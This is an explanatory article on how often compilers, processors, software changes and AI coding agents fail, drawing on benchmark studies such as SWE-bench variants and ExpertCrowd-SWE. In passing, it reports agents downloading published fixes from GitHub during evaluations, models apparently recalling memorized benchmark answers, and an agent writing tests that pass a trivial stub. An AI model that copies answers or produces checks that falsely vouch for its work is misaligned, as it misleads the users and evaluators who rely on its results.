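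Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Turning off optimisations, which programmers sometimes do to avoid compiler bugs, did not prevent 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM.

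Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through successive versions of LLVM and GCC. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of them, and LLVM 2.8 miscompiled 0.0002%, or about two in a million. GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled 0.0054%, or 54 in a million.

These rates may be far from those in everyday use. Csmith deliberately combines features in unusual ways, so its programs probably expose more bugs than ordinary code does. But it did not generate some common features, including strings and floating-point numbers. The compilers' developers had also fixed bugs that Csmith found earlier, which improved the later versions' results on this particular test. Yang and colleagues note that they could make the crash rate as high as they liked by setting the generator to produce more code that triggers known bugs.

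CompCert did much better than the other compilers. Its developers had proved mathematically that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith still found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not cover, and the main developer later extended the proof to include more of that part. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, but the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty code. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation, even after about six years of processor time. These results are good evidence for proof as a method, but they also support Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a proof is only as reliable as its description of the world.

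### The effect of compiler bugs on real programs

In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated whether compiler bugs found by random testing matter outside artificial tests. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing tools such as Csmith had found 27, users had reported ten, and a project to verify LLVM's optimisations had found eight. For each bug, they compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system, about 10 million lines of code in total, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code, whether the resulting machine code differed, and whether the difference made any of a package's own tests fail.

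For the 27 bugs from random testing, the compiler reached the faulty code in 70% of about 8,300 successful builds. The bugs changed the machine code in only 6% of builds, and the changes affected about 0.2% of the functions in the packages. They caused one test failure, in the command-line program zsh. The bugs that users had reported changed the machine code in 2% of builds and caused one test failure, in the database leveldb. The bugs from the verification project caused no test failures. In total, the 45 bugs caused two test failures in about 13,800 builds.

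A package's tests might miss a miscompilation, and technical problems prevented about 13% of the test runs. Marcozzi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the database SQLite, whose tests exercise more than 98% of its code. They found one more failure, which came from a miscompiled test rather than from SQLite itself. They also inspected a sample of the changed machine code by hand. Many of the changes had no effect on what the program did, and the rest would have caused a failure only under very unusual conditions.

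The study shows that a typical known miscompilation bug rarely disturbs a typical program. It doesn't give a compiler's failure rate, because each build tested the effect of one bug and nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs a compiler contains. At the same rate per bug, a release with ten such bugs would produce a test failure in about one package in 700, and a release with 100 would produce one in about one package in 70.

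No one has yet measured the failure rate per ordinary compilation. There is good evidence that miscompilations are rare in practice, but a figure such as "one in a million" would be a guess. Repeating a compilation would not help to measure the rate, because a compiler, like other conventional software, normally gives the same result each time. This consistency also lets a programmer reproduce and report a miscompilation, and a fix removes it for everyone.

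### Flaky tests

Programmers run automated tests to check whether a change has broken anything, but a flaky test can fail when nothing is wrong. John Micco's *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

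The last figure is so high because most changes do not break any given test, so false alarms can outnumber real failures even when they are rare. A programmer who sees a new failure has reason to suspect the test before the code, although each run is quite reliable.

Running a failed test again is an easy way to check whether the failure is real. Google let its programmers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. This removes many false alarms, but it can hide a real but intermittent fault.

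### Processors that miscalculate

Software also depends on the processor's cores, the units that carry out instructions, to do arithmetic correctly. In 2021, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* that a few cores per several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong results without any error message.

Dixit and colleagues at Facebook reported the same problem that year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. They tested hundreds of thousands of machines and identified hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, files went missing from a large data-processing job. The engineers eventually traced the loss to a single core that got 0 instead of 156 when it raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals. The software used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty.

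A 2023 study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, covered more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that a little under four in 10,000 were faulty.

These figures are shares of processors. The share of calculations that go wrong is far smaller, because most processors show no such defect and a defective one may still get almost every calculation right. How often a defective processor fails depends on which instructions a program uses and on conditions such as temperature, so a single failure rate per calculation would not mean much.

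### Changes to running software

The change failure rate is the share of changes released to users that degrade the service and need a remedy, such as undoing the change or releasing an urgent fix. The measure comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year. In the 2024 survey, the rate was about 5% for the best-performing group of teams, 10% and 20% for the two middle groups, and 40% for the lowest. The lowest group's rate in 2023 was 64%.

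These figures are rougher than Google's test data because they come from people's estimates. DORA also uses the change failure rate to sort teams into groups, which itself creates some of the difference between the groups. Still, a failure rate of 5% or more is ordinary even for teams that do well. A software change is also closer to a coding agent's task than a request or a flight hour is, so the measure is useful for judging how AI affects software projects.

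### Why accepted rates differ so much

The rates in this table range from tens of per cent to one in a billion. They measure different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the systems by reliability.

| System | Failure rate | Share of what | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to running software | 5% to 40% | Released changes | Survey estimates |
| Google's tests | 1.5% | Test runs with a flaky result | Measurement |
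| SIL 2 protection function | 0.1% to 1% | Demands | Target |
| Processors at Alibaba | Just under 0.04% | Processors with a defect | Measurement |
| Web service with four nines | 0.01% | Requests | Target |
| LLVM 2.8 | 0.0002% | Random test programs miscompiled | Measurement |
| Aircraft system | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hours, for each kind of catastrophic failure | Target |

The severity of a failure explains much of the range. The FAA's limits show this most clearly because they all use the same unit. They allow minor failures to happen a million times as often as catastrophic ones.

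Engineers also accept more failures when they can see them. A flaky test wastes some time, but the programmer knows it has failed and can run it again. They are stricter about hidden failures. The FAA expects aircraft manufacturers to eliminate, where practical, certain serious failures that could go unnoticed. If that isn't practical, one accepted approach is to limit how long the failure can stay hidden, so that the chance of its being present is at most one in 1,000. Much of the danger in the pipeline example also came from faults that stayed hidden until the next annual test.

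A failure that is easy to reverse is also more acceptable. A team can get 5% of its changes wrong and still keep a service available 99.99% of the time if it detects and reverses the bad changes quickly. O'Reilly describes releasing a change in phases or trying it on 1% of users first. If a bad change makes the service fail completely for 1% of users and the team undoes it after 30 minutes, it uses as much of the error budget as 18 seconds of full downtime. A monthly budget of 4.32 minutes would cover 14 such mistakes.

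Compilers fit this pattern less well. A miscompilation can be serious, and by definition the compiler gives no warning of it, yet most programmers use compilers without a stated target or a measured failure rate. Marcozzi and colleagues describe one argument for this trust, that developers' tests and heavy everyday use expose the serious bugs. Their results suggest that the remaining bugs do little harm to ordinary programs. For software that lives depend on, they consider intensive random testing of the compiler a basic requirement, and note that one could argue for a formally verified compiler instead.

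## Experiments on short and routine programming tasks

Programmers trust compilers partly because compilers rarely fail on ordinary code. The closest equivalent for a language model is a task so easy that a competent person would almost never fail it. Some of the best evidence on such tasks comes from school arithmetic and reading questions, because researchers can check the answers by hand. Programming tests are more relevant, but their recorded failures are harder to verify.

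### Errors on easy questions

Developers usually stop using a benchmark once scores level off at 90% to 95%, and they attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They cleaned questions from 15 older benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures to produce "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

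The researchers gave every question to several leading models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question mentioned ten cattle stalls and later twenty. They removed 26 of 300 school word problems sampled from the benchmark GSM8K and corrected the answer to one other. The method can miss a faulty question if every model happens to give the official answer.

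Faulty questions accounted for 48% of the models' errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, the models averaged 5.2 errors each, a failure rate of about 2%. The best model overall, OpenAI's o1 at its high-effort setting, had an average error rate of 0.75% across the five kinds of text question, and the worst, Mistral Small, had 11%. o1 correctly answered all 694 questions in four of the six mathematics sets. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar questions was probably below about 0.4%.

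Some of the errors followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated correctly that 4,422 pupils would fill 737 six-seat buses, then rounded that whole number up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A model with a low average failure rate can therefore still fail often on a narrow kind of question, and a user who asks many such questions will see a much higher rate.

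The models in that study date from January 2025 or earlier. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested even older models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They reported that questions people found easy were also easier for models, but that the models of the time were not fully reliable at any level of difficulty. Making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not changed this.

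Later results qualify this finding. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measured the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model answers every possible question correctly. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 126, or 15,876 products. Its first error came at 127 × 82, where it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. So there was a safe area for multiplication, at least with that exact prompt, but for other tasks it was tiny. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered that 11000 contains an odd number of ones and that an unbalanced string of 11 brackets was balanced.

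A coding agent can avoid such slips if it writes a line of code to do the counting instead of answering directly. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2, but *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, still found elementary questions that models from several companies get wrong. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

### Short functions and routine bug fixes

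In the simplest programming benchmarks, the model receives a short description of a function and has to write it. The best known is HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced along with their formula for pass@k. HumanEval+ has the same problems but about 80 times as many tests, to catch wrong solutions that passed the original tests. The online directory There's An AI For That, which collects benchmark scores, classes both HumanEval+ and MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems, as saturated.

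Precise recent failure rates for such functions are hard to find, probably because developers lose interest in saturated benchmarks. The directory's HumanEval+ list has a top score of 92.3%, but it includes only two models and was last updated in July 2025. Its LiveCodeBench list is more recent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro led it in April 2026 with 93.5%. However, LiveCodeBench uses newly published contest problems, many of which are harder than a routine function. These scores don't show whether a current model fails at one simple function in 50 or one in 5,000.

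The evidence for routine bug fixing is better. In HarnessTax (2026), Pan and colleagues combined seven models with three harnesses and ran each combination three times on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of mostly small, self-contained fixes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that the best combination solved 88 of its 90 attempts (97.8%). This result is impressive, but with so many combinations, luck probably raised the top score. The 90 attempts also covered only 30 tasks, and even a perfect score on 30 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

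*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used far more tasks. It included 447 fixes from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out those that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour and a few that needed a public web service. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's own harness, Claude Code, passed 422 of them and so failed 5% to 6%, depending on whether two tasks that could not be scored are included. Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the whole collection is flawed, so bad tasks could account for most of these failures. The agent may fail much less often on well-specified fixes, but this experiment cannot show how much less.

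The other models Liu and Han ran on these tasks were smaller or cheaper and failed much more often. The table shows the first run of each combination of model and harness. mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, and OpenCode is an open-source product with more tools.

| Model | Failures in Claude Code | In mini-SWE-agent | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
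| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.8% | 20.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30.3% | 28.5% | 33.4% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, except that Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode. The model's replies sometimes reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue.

### Which coding errors survive feedback

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) is the largest study of errors in generated code. It analysed 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed when run. Seven models wrote these programs as solutions to 1,651 contest-style problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The study left out programs that worked and programs that ran normally but printed a wrong answer, so the total is not a failure rate.

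About 61% of the programs failed to compile and the rest crashed. Another language model sorted the errors into types, and its labels matched those of human experts exactly in 81% to 91% of test cases, depending on the language and the kind of error. Many of the errors were elementary. In C++, 57% of the compilation errors were missing imports, where the program uses a library without the line that loads it. In Java and Rust, 43% were mismatched types, such as combining an ordinary integer with a special object for very large numbers. The most common cause of crashes in C, C++ and Java was reading past the end of a list or array.

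For part of the collection, the models saw the test results and could retry up to twice. They fixed about 80% of the missing imports, but only 12% of those programs then passed all their tests, usually because they had other faults. The models fixed fewer of the mismatched types (66%), and only 8% of the programs ended up correct. Adding an import is a single local edit, while changing a type can affect other parts of the program.

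Crashes were even harder to repair. After feedback, roughly 60% to 75% of the programs that had crashed still crashed or no longer compiled, depending on the type of error, and fewer than 10% passed all their tests. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced compilation errors in C++ from 6,706 to 5,909, mainly because they left out fewer imports, but barely changed the number of crashes in Java.

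Most of the seven models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and their results differed widely. On the same C++ problems, Qwen2.5-14B made 2,486 compilation errors, while the newest model, GPT-oss-120b, made 102, only one of which was a missing import. Modern coding agents also routinely compile their programs and read the error messages, so their users would rarely see a missing import. The results are more useful as a guide to the errors that may remain after this step, such as crashes. A compiler's message points directly to a missing import, but a crash may show only where the program stopped, and the model must then work out why.

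### Why models still fail at easy tasks

Small changes in wording can affect a model's results even when the task stays the same. Sato gave Qwen2.5-14B the same multiplication problems with five differently worded prompts, and its zero-error horizon ranged from 26 to 43. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy often differed between the two versions, both for 46 language models and for human participants. In programming, a failure rate measured with one description of each bug may therefore not apply when users describe the same bugs differently.

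Models also make mistakes when an easy problem looks like a familiar harder one. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind rewrote well-known puzzles to make them trivial. Even models trained to reason at length before answering failed on some of them, and making a puzzle easier did not always improve the results. If a river-crossing puzzle had a boat with room for everyone, for example, a model might still give the classic solution with several trips. Similarly, a model asked for a sorting function that puts blank entries first might put them last, because nearly all published examples do.

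Other mistakes come from differences between programming languages. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, 44% of the crashes in Rust were numeric overflows, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it, compared with about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust stops the program when it detects an overflow during testing, while the other three languages normally carry on, possibly with a wrong number. The models therefore did not necessarily make this mistake more often in Rust.

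In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an employee of the security company Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function into Python. The function takes an integer n and returns n + 1. All three models wrote a Python function that also returns n + 1, and none mentioned that the two functions can behave differently.

On most computers, an ordinary C integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the result of adding one to that number undefined, though many compiled programs produce the lowest negative number. Python integers have no fixed limit, so the Python function returns the next number.

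| n | C, if the program wraps round | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 42 | 42 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 |

The functions differ for just one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a handful of ordinary tests would almost certainly pass. The difference matters if, for instance, the function numbers messages and another part of the program expects the count to wrap round. The Python version would then need a different formula:

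(n + 1 + 2³¹) mod 2³² − 2³¹

If the original programmer knew that n would always be small, the simple translation is fine. If an overflow should never happen, the best translation might check for it and stop with an error. Trail of Bits treats the models' answer as a change of meaning, which is a little harsh, because the models' function agrees with the C version on every input for which C defines a result, and many programmers would write the same line. But the C code doesn't show which behaviour the rest of the program relies on, so a careful translator would point out the difference or ask.

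Missing context of this kind causes larger mistakes too. Trail of Bits describes a developer who asked Claude for help when Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code, stopped with an error. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, which can crash a Python program if the calls nest too deeply, and rewrote it. This removed the error, but the tool stopped producing output and its tests began to fail. The original function had been safe because its inputs could never cause more than a few nested calls. The real problem was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name. Claude's explanation had seemed plausible even to the person who wrote the function, but the existing tests exposed the mistake.

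### The limits of small public test sets

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of solving all of 30 tasks, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 97% chance, so a perfect score on 30 tasks does little to tell them apart. On the 447 tasks that Liu and Han used, the first agent would fail four or five on average and the second would usually fail none. That difference would often be enough to tell the two apart if the grading were perfect, but 22 to 45 of the tasks may be flawed, which could easily hide it.

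Random samples can also miss rare mistakes on simple inputs. Sato points out that a model could score 99.8% on all products up to 99 × 99 and still get a single-digit multiplication wrong. Checking every input catches such mistakes in small multiplication tables, but it is impossible for bug reports because nobody can list them all.

A more serious problem is that the answers to public tasks are often public too. In early runs by Liu and Han, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had web access, and in 71% of those runs they downloaded the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The researchers discarded the runs and cut off the agents' access to everything except the model. This prevented copying during the test, but the fixes may still have been in a model's training data. If so, the model's failure rate on a company's private code could be higher than on the benchmark. LiveCodeBench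 is designed to avoid this problem by using questions published after a model's training data ends, but contest questions are a poor substitute for the small fixes that take up much of a programmer's day.

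## Experiments on complex programming tasks

The shortest fixes in SWE-bench Verified change about five lines each. Measured failure rates for much larger jobs, such as adding a feature that affects several files, vary widely. The same model can fail about 1% of the tasks in one collection and 91% in another, depending on how researchers chose the tasks and what they counted as success.

### One hundred tasks by expert engineers

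*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests written for the study by practising engineers who freelance through Toptal. Each engineer picked a codebase they knew well, wrote a request that says what is wanted but not how to do it, and solved the task themselves. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines in four or five files. The tasks come from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. One of the hardest is to make the CirC compiler export its output in SystemVerilog, a language for describing hardware.

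The engineers' solutions are unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them, although the surrounding code is public. The agents also had no internet access.

Each task has its own grader, with a median of ten criteria whose weights add up to one. Nearly all the criteria are automatic checks of what the changed program does. Two further rules reflect conditions on which a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, would insist. A blocker is an essential criterion, and failing it caps the score. A gate is a condition that carries no weight, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing it reduces the score to zero. The score of a run is therefore:

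- 0, if any gate fails
- the weighted sum of the criteria or the cap, whichever is lower, if a blocker fails
- the weighted sum of the criteria in all other cases

Suppose a task has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and one of them is a blocker that caps the score at 0.6 if missed. A run scores 0.9 if it misses only one ordinary criterion, 0.6 if it misses only the blocker, and 0 if it edits the project's tests, even if it meets all ten criteria.

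Vrdoljak and colleagues checked that every grader gives full marks to the task author's solution and none to the unchanged code or to a change that only adds a comment. For 35 tasks, they also checked that the grader accepts a different correct solution. For the other 65, the only correct solution they tested was the task author's, so some of those graders may reject correct solutions that use a different approach.

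Each model attempted each task five times in the same basic harness, with up to 1,000 steps per run. The table gives each model's average score, the share of its runs that earned full credit, the number of tasks on which it earned full credit at least once, and the number on which it did so all five times.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved five times |
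|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The gap in average score between the two leading models is small enough to be due to chance. A paired comparison estimates the difference at between 1.4 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour and 9.7 points in Opus 5.5's.

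### Partial credit and full credit

Opus 5.5 earned an average score of 67.3%, but nearly three quarters of its runs missed full credit, which means that the change left something out or got something wrong. The average is therefore not the share of runs that fully succeeded. Counting only runs with full credit would understate how often Opus 5.5 produced something useful, since 83% of its runs scored at least 0.4.

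Both figures are correct, but they suit different users. A change that is 80% complete helps someone who plans to finish the work by hand. Anyone who wants to release the agent's code without checking it needs the full-credit rate, because a change that meets nine of ten requirements is still a failure if users depend on the tenth.

The gap between the average score and the full-credit rate widens as the number of requirements grows. If an agent meets each of ten equally weighted criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95% but it earns full credit in only 60% of runs. At 67.3% per criterion, the full-credit rate would be about 2%. The actual rate for Opus 5.5 is 26.6%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain tasks and runs. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Qwen 3.8 Max has a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,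 but DeepSeek earned full credit three times as often.

Full credit is a strict standard, since a reviewer might accept a change with one minor omission or ask for a quick correction. The blockers and gates give some idea of how many omissions were serious. Failed blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of all runs, and failed gates reduced the scores of another 2.3% to zero. The stronger models lost the most from these rules because they had more credit to lose. A model that is better on average can still fail a particular task every time. In one task, about how cancelling a job should affect its outcome, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%.

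Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output before finishing, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This probably makes some models look a little better than they would to a user. If Opus 5.5's 27 discarded runs counted as complete failures, its average score would fall to about 64% and its full-credit rate to about 25%.

### Consistency between runs

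GPT-6 Astra earned full credit slightly less often than Opus 5.5, but its results were more consistent from run to run. It solved 15 tasks on all five runs (pass^5), while Opus 5.5 solved nine. Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (pass@5), with 47 compared to 36 for GPT-6 Astra. On the 38 tasks that Opus 5.5 solved on some runs but not others, it succeeded on an average of 2.3 runs out of five.

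Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can run and check several attempts, while GPT-6 Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right. The advice is sound as a comparison, but neither model is dependable on these tasks. Even a user who knew the best model for each task could have counted on a complete solution for only 20 of the 100, because no model earned full credit on all five runs for any of the other 80.

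A steady average score can hide this variation. When Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the overall benchmark score separately for each of the five rounds, Claude Fable 5.1's result was the most stable, with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Yet its scores on individual tasks varied more between runs than any other model's, with a typical spread of 17 points. The good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks, which doesn't help a user with only one task.

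*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency in other kinds of work. Its 284 tasks consist of 124 questions about how a codebase behaves, 90 requests to write tests, and 70 refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. On average, the refactorings change more than twice as many lines as the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which was designed to be harder than SWE-bench Verified.

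Each agent attempted each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best performer, succeeded in 43.5% of single runs but solved only 29.2% of tasks in all three. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 31.6% and 14.4%. Across the agents, the share of tasks solved at least once (pass@3) was two to three times the share solved every time (pass^3). GPT-5.4's successes were concentrated on certain tasks. If it had had the same 43.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 8% of them in all three runs.

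Some of this inconsistency may come from the grading, because another language model judged many of the criteria. In a check on 30 answers, that model gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of criteria. An answer needs to meet about ten criteria to pass, so if the inconsistent verdicts are spread evenly, about 8% of answers have at least one, which could change a pass into a failure.

*SWE Atlas* also gives examples of incomplete work that ordinary tests would miss. On the refactoring tasks, every model passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time. Far fewer runs also met the criteria for clean code, often because the agent added new code without removing the old version.

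In one test-writing task, GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that applies a user's rules to incoming email. To check the tests, the grader replaced the whole function with a single line that returns zero. The tests still passed because GPT-5.4 had chosen a case in which the correct result was zero. A programmer who relies on tests that an agent wrote for its own code could therefore wrongly believe that the code works.

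### Tasks chosen for difficulty

Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* because they were difficult for current models. They also encouraged the engineers to combine two kinds of work in a task, such as improving speed while handling errors correctly, because tasks with only one kind were usually too easy. The failure rates therefore do not estimate how often agents fail at ordinary large tasks.

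Choosing benchmark tasks for their difficulty can produce almost any failure rate. If an agent fails 100 of the 2,000 tasks that a company gives it in a year, its failure rate is 5%, but on a benchmark made up of just those 100 tasks it would be 100%. Selecting hard tasks is reasonable when the aim is to compare models, since tasks that every model solves don't help to distinguish them. However, the results then apply to hard tasks and are a poor guide to how often models fail at average ones.

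DeepSWE is a collection of 113 original tasks from 91 codebases. Four of the seven models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leaders) scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it, according to leaderboard figures that Vrdoljak and colleagues cite, so each failed about 28% of the time. With 113 tasks and one run per task, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so the differences are too small to show which of the four is best. Their average scores differ much more on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ranging from 32.5% to 67.3%.

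The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, harnesses and grading, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. DeepSWE grades each run as a pass or a failure, while *ExpertCrowd-SWE* awards partial credit. But even the full-credit rates on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 3.0% for DeepSeek and 26.6% for Opus 5.5, are further apart than the two models' DeepSWE scores, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters a lot.

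### Tests that reject correct solutions

Graders make mistakes in both directions, and these mistakes limit how low a failure rate researchers can measure. Let f be the agent's true failure rate, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then:

measured failure rate = f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × r

If a grader rejects 5% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones, an agent that fails 1% of the time will have a measured failure rate of about 5.8%, and a perfect agent will have one of 5%. Most of the recorded failures are correct solutions that the grader rejected, so an improvement from 1% to zero would be hard to notice.

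OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole collection and well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%.

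The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests cover all three problems that the original fix addressed.

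Recent agents pass more of these tasks than such flaws should allow, perhaps partly because they have memorized answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description does not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the published fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Low failure rates on SWE-bench Verified, including those in the previous section, may therefore be partly due to memorization.

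OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading, much as in the older collection. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so flawed tasks could account for many of the remaining failures.

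Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried to remove these flaws. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that AI agents had flagged. When they corrected a description, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution wrote a solution from the new description. They kept the correction only if this solution passed the tests. For example, in a task from the security scanner Vuls, the test required the app name "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". The corrected description includes an instruction to remove ".app".

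Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, which together make up 66% of the collection. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, partly because many of the repairs were changes to the grading programs that may not have affected any result.

Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 remaining tasks, a failure rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.6%). This is strong evidence that flaws in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures, but several things may have made the rate unusually low. The reviewers looked for flaws by examining failed runs from Opus 5 and one other model, so they were more likely to repair tasks that Opus 5 had failed. The corrected descriptions also give agents more information than many real requests do. Finally, the original fixes are public, and models may have learned some of them in training.

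Dan and colleagues also report results for a subset of 51 hard tasks. Three of the models tested on this subset also appear in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, though with different harnesses and in some cases different settings.

| Model | Failures on SWE-Bench Pro V2 | On its 51 hard tasks | Runs without full credit on ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.9% | 7.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1% | 9.8% | 76.6% |
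| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.1% | 41.2% | 96.2% |

Fable 5.1 fails less often than GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark and more often on the other, so a single failure rate for "complex tasks" would be misleading. These results suggest that the best agents rarely fail at changes to several files when the requirements are detailed and the tests match them, but often fail when the request is short, the solution is long, and the agent has to discover unwritten conventions in the code. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributes to the failure rate.

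### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A grader can also miss failures. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. They had a language model write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the agent's patch and the original human fix. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the patch.

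One task required a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, ignoring missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote code that drops missing values from each list separately and stops with an error if the lists then have different lengths. The code passed the original test because the same number of values was missing from each list. When Yu and colleagues removed a single x value, the code failed.

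The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On the 26 of these in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%) were wrong. The researchers also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had missed some failures. In total, they found 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had counted as successes.

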